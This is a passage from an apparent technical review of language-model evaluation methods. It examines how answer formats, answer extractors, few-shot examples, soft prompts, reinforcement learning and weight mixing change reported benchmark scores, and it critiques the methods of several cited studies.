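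On multiple-choice tests, the knowledge mark is based on the likelihood the model assigns to each option. On open questions, another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. To earn the format mark, a multiple-choice response must match one of the options exactly, as in "A. Berlin". For open questions, Qwen3-32B checks whether the response follows the expected form, such as GSM8K's "####" before the final number.

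Erkan and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets. With a trained soft prompt, format-following rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. This took only about 40 training steps for multiple-choice tests and about 80 for open questions. Post-trained models also followed the formats better with a soft prompt. If 640 solved questions improve format-following but not knowledge accuracy, it seems unlikely that a handful of demonstrations from the same source would teach a model much about the subject.

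#### Did the vectors learn only the format?

The vectors were trained on solved questions from the benchmark, so they could in principle have learned more than a format. Ten vectors can store few facts, but they can change how a model works through a problem. In a blog post with the same title, Erkan shows a tuned model solving a problem about seashells. The solution contains notes such as `<<2*12=24>>`, a peculiarity of GSM8K's solutions, so the vectors had evidently learned the dataset's way of writing out calculations as well as the final marker. Kojima and colleagues found that getting a model to write out its working can raise accuracy a great deal.

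The flat knowledge curve is therefore the main evidence that the vectors supplied only the format, and for open questions it depends on a lenient judge. A base model that keeps writing may give several answers, and the judge accepts the response if any of them is right. Tuning makes the model stop after one answer, which removes the extra chances to be right. If tuning also improved the reasoning, the two effects could cancel out and leave the curve flat. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, because likelihood scoring involves no written response.

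#### Why three examples scored near zero

Erkan and colleagues also report that soft prompts did much better than three demonstrations. Under exact matching, the base models' few-shot scores were near zero, which is surprising given how well GPT-3 did with examples. The scores were low partly because base models keep writing after they answer. In the seashell problem, the untuned base model calculates the correct answer, 16, then repeats the question, answers 8, and continues.

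Evaluators can deal with this more simply by cutting off the extra text. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a method for evaluating base models, puts "Problem:" before each question in the prompt and stops the model as soon as it writes that word again. Its examples end with the answer in a box, and its prompt contains almost no instructions, since these can confuse a base model. *InfiX-V1* (2026) fixes the number of demonstrations and the maximum response length for each benchmark and uses the same settings for every model. It warns that even a stray space at the end of a prompt can change a base model's score. The near-zero scores reported by Erkan and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how well few-shot prompting works when the evaluator cuts off the extra text.

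#### Predicting the ranking after post-training

A developer with several base models may want to know which will be best after post-training. Erkan and colleagues ranked base models by their scores and counted how many swaps of adjacent models it would take to match the ranking of the post-trained versions. Ranking by soft-prompted scores took fewer swaps than ranking by zero-shot or few-shot scores.

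The baseline was easy to beat, though, because most of the models were tied near zero, and Erkan notes that the program then sorted them alphabetically. One of the rankings without soft prompts was about 11 swaps away from the post-trained order, while seven models in random order would be 10.5 swaps away on average. Comparing soft prompts with few-shot responses that the same lenient judge had marked for correctness would be more informative.

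Testing base models directly, without soft prompts, has worked well in at least one case. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested four base models on 500 software repair tasks, then gave them the same light fine-tuning. The models ranked in the same order before and after. Two rankings of four models would match by chance only one time in 24, but the paper treats the result as no more than a consistency check.

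### How much of a gain from reinforcement learning is format

Post-training, like demonstrations, can change where a model writes its answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much this change contributes to gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a program checks the model's answers, mostly to mathematics or coding problems, and rewards correct ones. Developers often report that the training also improves scores on unrelated tests such as MMLU, and take this as a sign that the model has learned something general.

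Lyu's method needs no new training. It takes the responses of a base model and its trained successor and scores the same text with two extractors. One is copied from public evaluation code. The other, which Lyu wrote, accepts an answer in a box or one clearly stated in the text, as in "the answer is B". The gains are

reported gain = accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the base model, with the public extractor

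gain in answers = the same difference, with Lyu's extractor

format share = (reported gain − gain in answers) / reported gain

In one example, a science question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, finishes with a sentence that names option B, 5 m/s, as correct, while its trained successor puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits only the trained model. Here are the gains that different extractors find in the two models' responses to 500 such questions:

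| Where the extractor looks | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Only in the box (two public extractors) | +30.6 points |
| In the box or a clearly stated answer (Lyu's extractor) | +9.8 points |
| In the box, then for letters anywhere in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's extractor) | +1.0 points |
| On a line with "Answer:" (OpenAI's simple-evals) | −1.8 points |

Even Lyu's figure is probably too high here. The extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses and 7 of the trained model's, but many of those 56 contained the right answer in an unusual form.

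The main result comes from four pairs of models, built on three 7-billion-parameter base models, and from three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with public extractors but only 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor, so format accounted for 82% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 87%). The base models stated most of their answers in ordinary sentences, while the trained models put most of theirs in boxes. On free-form mathematics, where both already used boxes in at least 96% of the readable responses, the extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain.

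Lyu also had language models read 2,720 of the responses, without showing them the correct answer or which model had written each response. Their readings matched the letter chosen by Lyu's extractor in 98.6% of the cases where the extractor found one. They also found some answers that the extractor had missed, and these were more often correct for the trained models. The format share calculated from these readings was 77%.

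#### Limits of the 82% figure

The 82% figure covers only comparisons in which the public extractor reported a clear gain. A large shift in format produces a large reported gain, so this rule favours comparisons with a high format share. When Lyu included every comparison with a non-zero gain, the share was 75%. The share also depends heavily on the extractor. It was about 84% for the two extractors that read only boxed answers and 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's, which also looks for letters in the text.

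The share also depended on the prompt. It was 86% when the prompt itself included no request for a box and 79% when it did. In a pilot with another prompt, the share was only 31% for one pair of models. The base model gave no readable answer of any kind in 45% of its responses, and much of the trained model's improvement came from answering at all. In the terms used for demonstrations, training had taught it to recognise the task. Lyu also used each model's chat template if it had one, which can affect a base model's score.

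For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe, the format share was only 2%, with an interval of −19% to 20%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training could do little to improve its formatting. One pair is not enough to tell whether the difference comes from size, the training recipe or the base model. Lyu also did not reproduce any developer's published evaluation. At least 13 of 17 published results of this kind were scored from generated text, so they could include a format gain of unknown size.

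None of Lyu's prompts contained demonstrations. A few examples with boxed answers would probably have led the base models to box many more of their own answers, reducing the reported gain. An evaluator who compares a zero-shot base model with its trained version may therefore credit the training with an improvement that a few examples could have produced.

#### Training with and without a required marker

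Lyu compared finished models, so the study doesn't directly show which part of the training changed the format. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained models with different rewards. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 62.7 points under strict scoring when the reward required both a correct answer and the "####" marker, but only 7.3 points when it required just a correct answer. SmolLM2-1.7B gained 31.2 points with the first reward and lost 0.8 with the second. Most of the gain under strict scoring therefore depended on rewarding the marker.

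Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on two sets of 7,377 solutions that were identical except for the final marker. The model learned to prefer whichever marker it had seen, but its accuracy under lenient scoring dropped from about 70% to about 55%. A model can become better at a format while giving fewer right answers, and strict scoring alone could make this look like progress.

### Scoring by likelihood

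Likelihood scoring avoids answer extraction. The default version of MMLU in lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the four options, so moving the answer into a box can't change the score. But the model still has to connect each letter with its option, and small models or models early in pretraining are often bad at this.

Luan and colleagues therefore removed the letters and the list of options. They compared the probability of complete texts such as "The capital of China is Beijing" and "The capital of China is Shanghai". To test the method, they used models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, saved at many points during pretraining, and checked whether scores rose steadily as training went on. Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation:

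τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

where n is the number of saved models and P is the number of pairs in which the one with more training scores higher. A steady rise gives 1 and a random order gives about 0.

| Benchmark | 1B model, letters → full text | 2B model, letters → full text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.64 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.83 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.87 |

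The smaller model benefited most, as one would expect if it had trouble with the letters. On open questions, the prompts with examples and a stop word made scores much steadier on one set of college mathematics problems for the 1B model (the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.68), but less steady on Minerva Math for both models. Scores can also rise steadily because a model is becoming more fluent, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the method measures knowledge.

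The choice of method also affects how much instruction tuning seems to help. When Bondielli and colleagues tested models by ranking full statements, tuning made little difference to accuracy. Prompting for answers became more accurate than ranking at a much smaller model size for tuned models than for base models. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its existing preferences into an answer, which agrees with the flat knowledge curves from soft-prompt tuning.

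But statement rankings are a crude measure of knowledge. For nearly all the models, the two most likely statements were almost equally probable, so a small difference in wording could decide the result. The method also doesn't let the model calculate. For the cart question, a model would have to assign a higher probability to "The cart's acceleration is 4 m/s²" than to the same sentence with 9 m/s², without first dividing 12 by 3. A model that knows the law could easily fail. Any likelihood scoring that doesn't let the model write out its reasoning has the same problem, so it is unsuitable for testing reasoning models at their best.

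### Matching free answers to a reference

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) recommends removing the options from multiple-choice questions and letting the model answer freely. A second language model, given the question and the correct answer, then decides whether the response matches that answer. This is easier than judging a response without a reference answer, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

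They tested this on the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can reliably check free-form answers. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. All the figures are for responses by Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Matching to the reference, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Matching to the reference, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion | 0.98 |
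| Judging without the reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

Multiple choice did badly mainly because it gave too much credit. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer by itself. Some of that credit may come from clues in the options. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. A model that sees the question may not use these clues, but they make it harder to treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of knowledge, even when every answer is readable.

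Answer matching, however, requires questions with one specific answer, and many multiple-choice questions don't have one. "Which of these is a vector?" makes no sense without its options, and "Name a vector" has too many right answers for a single reference. For some tasks, it is also easier to check an answer directly than to match it to a reference. If a problem asks for any network that contains a loop, checking a given network for a loop is easy, but deciding whether a large network is the same as the reference is hard.

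Matching handles differences in wording, so "4 metres per second squared" would count as 4 m/s², but it doesn't make a model answer the question. If a base model answers 16, repeats the question and then answers 8, the evaluator still has to decide which answer counts, or use demonstrations and a stop word so that the model gives only one.

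## Comparing paired models with and without examples

In the simplest test of what examples contribute, a researcher gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same questions with and without solved examples in the prompt. If the theory of a narrower prior is right and post-training already supplies the task and the format, the examples should raise the base model's score much more than the tuned model's. Most of the evidence supports this prediction, but one large comparison from 2026 reports the opposite.

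### Early results

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noted that GPT-3 did much worse without examples than with them, and suspected that this was because a bare question looks too unlike pretraining text. They trained LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. For each test, they excluded all datasets of the same type from this training. FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten it also beat GPT-3 with examples.

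FLAN still gained from demonstrations, and it gained most on tasks with complex outputs. That would make sense if the examples mainly conveyed format, because a complicated output is easier to show than to describe in an instruction. Instruction tuning helped little when the prompt was already ordinary text to continue. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution, most of which were phrased as unfinished text.

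*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested more than ten open instruction-tuned models and found that demonstrations had mixed effects. The models also differed widely in how much tuning had helped them. Averaged over five problem-solving tests, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 29.5 points above its base model, Vicuna scored 1.0 above its own, and Dolly V2 scored 0.7 below. The gap between paired models depends heavily on the base model and the training data, so a result from one pair may not hold for another.

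### Base models with examples against tuned models without them

For *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, researchers in Darmstadt and Bath asked whether instruction tuning gives a model new abilities or does roughly what examples do for a base model. They tuned two sizes of Llama-2 and Mistral 7B on 20,000 prompts drawn from 37 of FLAN's datasets. They then compared each tuned model without examples to its base model with and without examples on 21 tasks. These are some of the scores for Llama-2 13B:

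| Task | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 9.1 | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

Seven of the 21 tasks were of types that did not appear in the tuning data. On all seven, the base model with examples scored 0.8 to 10.0 points higher than the tuned model without them, although both models scored close to chance on three. The tuned model had a large lead on SNLI because its training included questions from SNLI.

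The GSM8K score of 0.7% without examples is a poor measure of arithmetic ability. The researchers list 25% as the score for guessing, so a model that always gave a valid answer should have done far better. Mistral 7B showed the reverse pattern. Without examples, its base model scored 29.7% on GSM8K and its tuned version scored 1.9%. The researchers report that the tuned version tended to add extra text. On some multiple-choice questions, it printed all the options and put a check mark emoji next to its choice, which the scoring program could not interpret.

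The researchers' main evidence is a significant correlation across tasks between the scores of base models with examples and those of tuned models without them. They take this as a sign that pretraining limits both in the same way. But guessing scores anywhere from 14% on tasks with seven options to 50% on tasks with two, and translation is scored on a different scale, so even two unrelated models would tend to rank the tasks similarly. For Llama-2 13B, the rank correlation calculated from average scores is about 0.68 between the tuned model and the base model with examples. It is already about 0.46 when the base model has no examples, although that model mostly scored no better than guessing. The correlation of 0.68 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared limit than it seems.

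#### Examples written by a model

Another experiment in the study gives more evidence about what the examples supplied. The researchers trained a version of Llama-2 13B to write two examples of a task before answering a question, then gave those examples to the base model in place of real ones. On GSM8K, the base model scored 52.0% with the generated examples, achieving 89% of the gain from real ones. It did better with generated examples than with real ones on English and German translation (25.5 against 12.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation), but much worse on SQuAD (54.5 against 79.0).

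The model that wrote the examples was tuned from the same base model on data that did not include GSM8K, so its examples are very unlikely to have contained mathematics new to the base model. Yet they produced most of the improvement. They most likely worked by showing the base model what kind of answer to write and prompting it to use what it had already learned.

The conclusion that tuned models have no abilities beyond those of base models with examples is harder to extend to current models, because the tuned models in this comparison had very light post-training, with a single pass over 20,000 prompts and no reinforcement learning. The main comparison also never gave the tuned models examples, so it can't show whether examples would have helped them less than they helped the base models.

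### Paired models that read images

Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested both base and tuned models, with and without examples. Their benchmark, *FEWMMBENCH*, is for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They ran it on 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, including three base models that also had a tuned version. This table shows the accuracy of these three pairs without examples and with four randomly chosen ones.

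| Model | Base, none | Base, four | Tuned, none | Tuned, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 18.4% | 62.2% | 65.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.2% | 79.1% | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| xGen-MM (4B) | 15.8% | 38.4% | 70.0% | 68.8% |

With examples, the base models gained 23 to 44 points, while the tuned ones changed by −1 to +4. The base Qwen2-VL-7B almost caught up with its tuned version. The examples eliminated about two thirds of the base model's errors and less than a fifth of the tuned model's, so the tuned model's smaller room for improvement doesn't explain the difference.

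Guessing at random on this benchmark would score at least about 38%, because seven of its 13 sets of questions mostly ask the model to pick the right one of two captions, and the other six offer at most four options. Without examples, all three base models scored less than that, most likely because many of their responses contained no answer that the scoring program could find. With four examples, xGen-MM's base model gained 23 points but only reached the level of guessing, so the gain isn't evidence that it understood the images any better.

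The content of the examples seems to have mattered little. When a retrieval program picked examples similar to the test question, the base Qwen2-VL-7B scored 77.9%, slightly less than with random examples. Using eight examples instead of four did not consistently improve scores in any group of models.

Of the 23 models that the paper lists as instruction-tuned, 11 scored higher with four random examples, 11 scored lower and one scored the same. The average change was +0.4 points, but individual scores moved by as much as 7 points in either direction.

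Format alone doesn't explain one result. Examples only minimally improved the accuracy of Idefics2-8B, a tuned model, on commonsense questions when it had to write its answers. When Dogan and colleagues instead compared the likelihood the model assigned to each option, examples raised its accuracy by a large margin, to above 90%. Likelihood scoring always yields an answer, so the examples must have changed which option the model preferred.

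### A comparison with the opposite result

According to *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, it is the tuned models that depend on examples. The study covers eight pairs, from Qwen3-0.6B to Kimi-K2 with a trillion parameters. All scores are pass@20, so one correct attempt out of 20 is enough. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Base, none | Base, eight | Tuned, none | Tuned, eight |
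|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5% | 93.3% | 72.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3B | 56.7% | 73.9% | 61.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 96.2% | 67.0% | 97.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 95.4% | 58.2% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 69.9% | 95.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 67.6% | 95.8% |

Eight examples raised the tuned models' scores by 23 points on average and the base models' by 2. Without examples, the base version of Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points higher than its tuned version. The paper suggests that tuning makes models more sensitive to the form of the prompt, and that base models can reason well without examples.

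#### Unequal attempts

The researchers generated the 20 attempts differently for the two groups. For the base models, they used CoT decoding, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens and continues each with the most probable text, so every attempt starts with a different token. For the tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.05 the power is 20. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, the odds between them become

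(0.60 / 0.40)²⁰ ≈ 3,325

so the model picks the first token 99.97% of the time. The tuned models' 20 samples must often have been nearly identical.

This matters a great deal for pass@20. If a model solves a problem in 20% of varied, independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 is correct is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the 20 attempts are copies of one another, the chance stays at 20%. CoT decoding doesn't produce fully independent attempts, but they vary far more than attempts sampled at a temperature of 0.05. The researchers wanted to see whether base models with a stronger sampling method could match tuned ones, and they left comparing both groups under the same method to future work. Their results therefore can't show that a base model is better than its tuned version under equal conditions.

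#### Unequal answer formats

The tuned models were sampled the same way with and without examples, so an unequal number of attempts can't explain why examples helped them so much. With eight examples and 20 nearly identical attempts per problem, the tuned Qwen3-8B solved 96% of the problems, so it evidently could do the arithmetic they required.

The tuned models' scores without examples also look odd on their own. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 84.8% on GSM8K, while Kimi-K2, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored 67.6%. Yet the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on Math-500, which has much harder problems. Five very different large models all scored between 58% and 70% on GSM8K, which suggests a shared problem with the test.

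The required answer format is a plausible cause. The researchers told the tuned models to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format in which a stray quotation mark can make the whole response unreadable. A repair program fixed some of the broken responses. The base models could write ordinary text, from which a small language model extracted the first final answer. If the larger tuned models often broke the JSON or put more than a number in the answer field, examples could have fixed the format and restored the lost points. This is a conjecture, and a count of unreadable responses would test it.

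On Math-500, the paper itself shows how much scoring can matter. The researchers ran two grading programs on the same responses:

| Model | Base model's lead, first grader | Base model's lead, second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Kimi-K2 | −0.4 points | 0.4 points |

In one case, the second grader marked a correct answer of one quarter wrong because the model had used a slightly different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected the answer "C" where the key had "(C)" in a particular typesetting command. On a harder variant of the test, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% with one grader and 68.1% with the other, a bigger difference than most of the study's gaps between base and tuned models. The extractor that Cheng and colleagues corrected had distorted GSM8K scores in a similar way.

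#### Signs of errors in the data

The study's other main test uses the medical calculations in MedCalc, with one example instead of eight. The paper reports that this example lowered the base Llama-3B's score from 62.1% to 46.4% and SmolLM-3B's from 61.9% to 44.8%. But the two models' scores without examples agree to two decimal places in six of seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. Two models from different developers are very unlikely to match so closely, so one set of scores may be a copying error.

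Qwen3 also has duplicate results. The 0.6-billion-parameter base model with one example has the same results in every category as the 8-billion-parameter base model without examples. At least one of these sets of results is probably wrong, so the apparent effect of the example on either model is unreliable.

The base models' scores are also identical whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning or a direct answer. The researchers may have used one set of responses for both conditions, so the identical scores are not evidence that the wording has no effect on base models. The tuned models' scores changed a lot, with the tuned Llama3-70B's rising from 21.8% to 44.9% when the prompt asked for reasoning.

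Without the four smaller pairs, the MedCalc results look much more like those of other studies:

| Model | Base, gain from one example | Tuned, gain from one example |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +9.0 | +16.1 |
| Llama3-70B | +9.9 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +16.0 | +9.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | +13.2 | +4.7 |

Three of the four base models gained more than their tuned versions, with an average gain of 12 points against 7. The claim that tuned models depend more on examples therefore rests mainly on GSM8K, where the tuned models' scores without examples are the hardest to trust. Across all eight base models and both tests, examples raised ten of the 16 scores and lowered six, but some of these changes involve the doubtful rows.

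The base models' lead on MedCalc may come partly from luck. Without examples, the base Qwen3-0.6B solved 93% of the questions in the diagnosis category, more than the much larger base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 (68%) and Qwen3-14B (90%). If the answers in this category are small whole numbers, as many clinical scores are, 20 varied attempts could often include the right one by chance, unlike 20 nearly identical ones.

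### Examples that lower reasoning models' scores

The studies so far mostly used short examples and models that don't reason at length by default. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, usually because it was trained with reinforcement learning or on the output of another reasoning model. The short worked solutions in older benchmarks might make such a model perform worse because they are less thorough than its own reasoning.

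*From Harm to Help* tested whether better examples would solve this. The researchers took solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for other problems, selected those closest to each test question, and gave them to five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models included versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, so the examples matched the style of their training data. The tests were AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

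| Examples | Drop on AIME 2025 | Drop on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 6 to 16 points | 1 to 5 points |
| Three | up to 35 points | 4 to 8 points |

Every model did worse with examples on both tests, and adding more examples made the drop larger. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth over 3 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all five models on both tests.

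#### Two proposed causes

The researchers argue that the models copy steps from an example worded like the question and fail to adapt its method when the question needs a different version. One question involves choosing chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has both neighbours chosen. The example forbade certain pairs of neighbours and listed those pairs one by one. The model should have listed the forbidden groups of three chairs in the same way. Instead, it ruled out any two adjacent chairs, which is a stricter condition and gives a different count.

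The researchers' main case of copying is less convincing. The question is about eight-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The example splits the same digits into two groups with sums of about 18, for a different purpose. The model then assumed that the digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do those in even positions. The researchers describe this as a misapplied shortcut, but it is correct if each digit appears once. The digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even, and it can be at most 26 − 10 = 16. For the number to be divisible by 11, the difference must also be a multiple of 11, so it must be zero. The model may still have reached this correct step for a bad reason, or later forgotten that the last digit must be even.

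The examples could also do harm simply because R1's solutions are very long. Comparing them with equally long but irrelevant text would help separate the effect of length from that of misleading content. Testing the base models on the same prompts would also help, since the study includes only post-trained ones. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, short examples without worked steps also lowered a large model's accuracy in some fields, by displacing a formula it knew.

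#### A remedy that uses examples indirectly

A simple fix is to let the model reason with the example in the prompt, then remove the example and have it answer from the question and its reasoning. This recovered part of the loss for the two models tested, but they still did worse overall than with no example.

The researchers' full method, Insight-to-Solve, has more steps:

1. The model compares the example question with the test question and lists similarities and differences.
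2. It uses this comparison to pick out the parts of the example's solution that should carry over.
3. It solves the test question with these notes, without seeing the example's solution.

An extended version also has the model criticise and revise its reasoning a few times. These are the results on AIME 2025, along with those for majority voting, which takes the most common of 32 answers generated without examples:

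| Model | No examples | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Majority of 32, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

Both versions beat a single attempt without examples, but voting did slightly better than either for all three models. On GPQA Diamond, the version with revision beat voting for two of the three. The method also requires several rounds of writing, and extra computation tends to improve accuracy by itself. The results show that examples need not hurt accuracy if the model extracts advice from them first. The results are weaker evidence that the examples add anything beyond what the same amount of extra computation would.

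### Developers' advice and a recent test

Developers of reasoning models were wary of examples by 2025. *From Harm to Help* reports that DeepSeek evaluated R1 without examples and warned that the usual few-shot prompts with worked solutions might lower its models' scores. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommended avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. That advice concerns prompts that elicit or demonstrate reasoning, so it may not apply to a short example of the required output.

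Examples can still help models that answer directly. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of six datasets. In every condition, the prompts specified the answer format, and some told the model to write only the answer.

| Dataset | No examples | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
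|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5% | 62.5% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Following directions | 66.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 90.0% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Social situations | 77.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Fact checking | 80.5% | 81.5% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
| Average | 74.5% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 76.9% |

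Hundreds of examples raised the average score by only 2 to 3 points, about as much as four examples did for the tuned Qwen2-VL models. Adding more examples did not reliably help. When a retrieval program picked the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300, the average was 78.3%, slightly higher than with all 300 in the prompt. On BoolQ, where the question includes a passage containing the answer, every number of examples tested gave a slightly lower score than no examples.

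Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best method on any dataset they could test. But the second-best method often used examples too, so that comparison doesn't test whether examples are better than none. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gains of 7 points on logical fallacies and 6 on fact checking are suggestive at most. Without a base version of GPT-4o-mini to test, we also can't tell how much of the benefit of examples post-training had already provided.

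### What removing the examples can show

Comparing prompts with and without examples measures their total effect on the score. If S = K × F, with the subscript 0 for no examples and k for k examples, the change in score is

Sₖ − S₀ = K₀ × (Fₖ − F₀) + Fₖ × (Kₖ − K₀)

The term with Fₖ − F₀ is the gain from more readable answers, and the term with Kₖ − K₀ is the gain from more correct ones. Removing the examples shows only the sum of these two gains.

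Either term alone could produce a large rise in a base model's score. If its instruction-tuned counterpart scores as high without examples, better readability becomes a more plausible cause, but post-training could also have enabled the tuned model to solve more problems.

The two terms can also cancel. Suppose a tuned model answers 80% of questions correctly without examples, and the scorer can read 90% of those correct answers. Adding examples makes every correct answer readable but leads the model to skip steps, so only 72% of its answers are correct. The score is 72% with or without examples, and an experiment that only removed the examples would find no effect.

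## Changing the strength or aim of post-training

A base model and its released tuned version represent only the start and end of post-training, and they differ in many ways at once. Some researchers therefore change the training itself by scaling its effect up or down, training a model towards one narrow goal, or adding training to restore what earlier training weakened. Others use tasks whose answers a model can't know in advance, such as predicting a particular person's survey replies. In these tasks, demonstrations can supply information the model needs as well as the output format.

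### Mixing the weights of two models

A base model and its tuned version contain the same set of numbers, called weights, with different values. Partial adaptation moves every weight part of the way from one to the other:

W_λ = W_base + λ × (W_instruct − W_base)

The result is the base model when λ = 0 and the tuned model when λ = 1. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the tuned one, λ = 0.5 sets it to 0.24. The method needs no further training.

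İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth on 18 pairs of models. They tested the mixtures on 21 datasets, covering trivia, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and financial texts, with 1 to 20 randomly chosen demonstrations per prompt. They also measured instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers to open-ended questions with those of an older GPT-4 model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, adjusted for the length of its answers.

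These are the results for six of the pairs. The last column compares the best mixture with the fully tuned model.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mixture | Best λ | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
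| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −7.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not tested |

The best λ was below 1 for all 18 models. For 17 of them, a mixture beat both the base and the tuned model, by up to 2.5 points. The base model beat its tuned version in nine pairs, and the averages over all pairs were almost the same (59.4 and 59.1).

Whether the base or tuned model scored higher seems to depend partly on when the model came out. The base model scored higher for Llama-2, the first Llama-3 models and the first version of Mistral 7B, while the tuned model scored higher for Llama-3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 and a later version of Mistral 7B. Newer post-training may do less harm to few-shot performance. İrsoy and colleagues note that Llama 3.3's developers averaged several saved versions of the model, which could have had an effect similar to partial adaptation.

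#### How λ was chosen and how the prompts looked

İrsoy and colleagues picked the best λ on the same 21 datasets they used to report the gains, and describe no separate data for choosing it. The best of nine scores tends to be a little too high. The best λ was below 1 in all 18 models, but this would happen about 12% of the time even if λ had no effect and the scores varied at random, since (8/9)¹⁸ ≈ 0.12.

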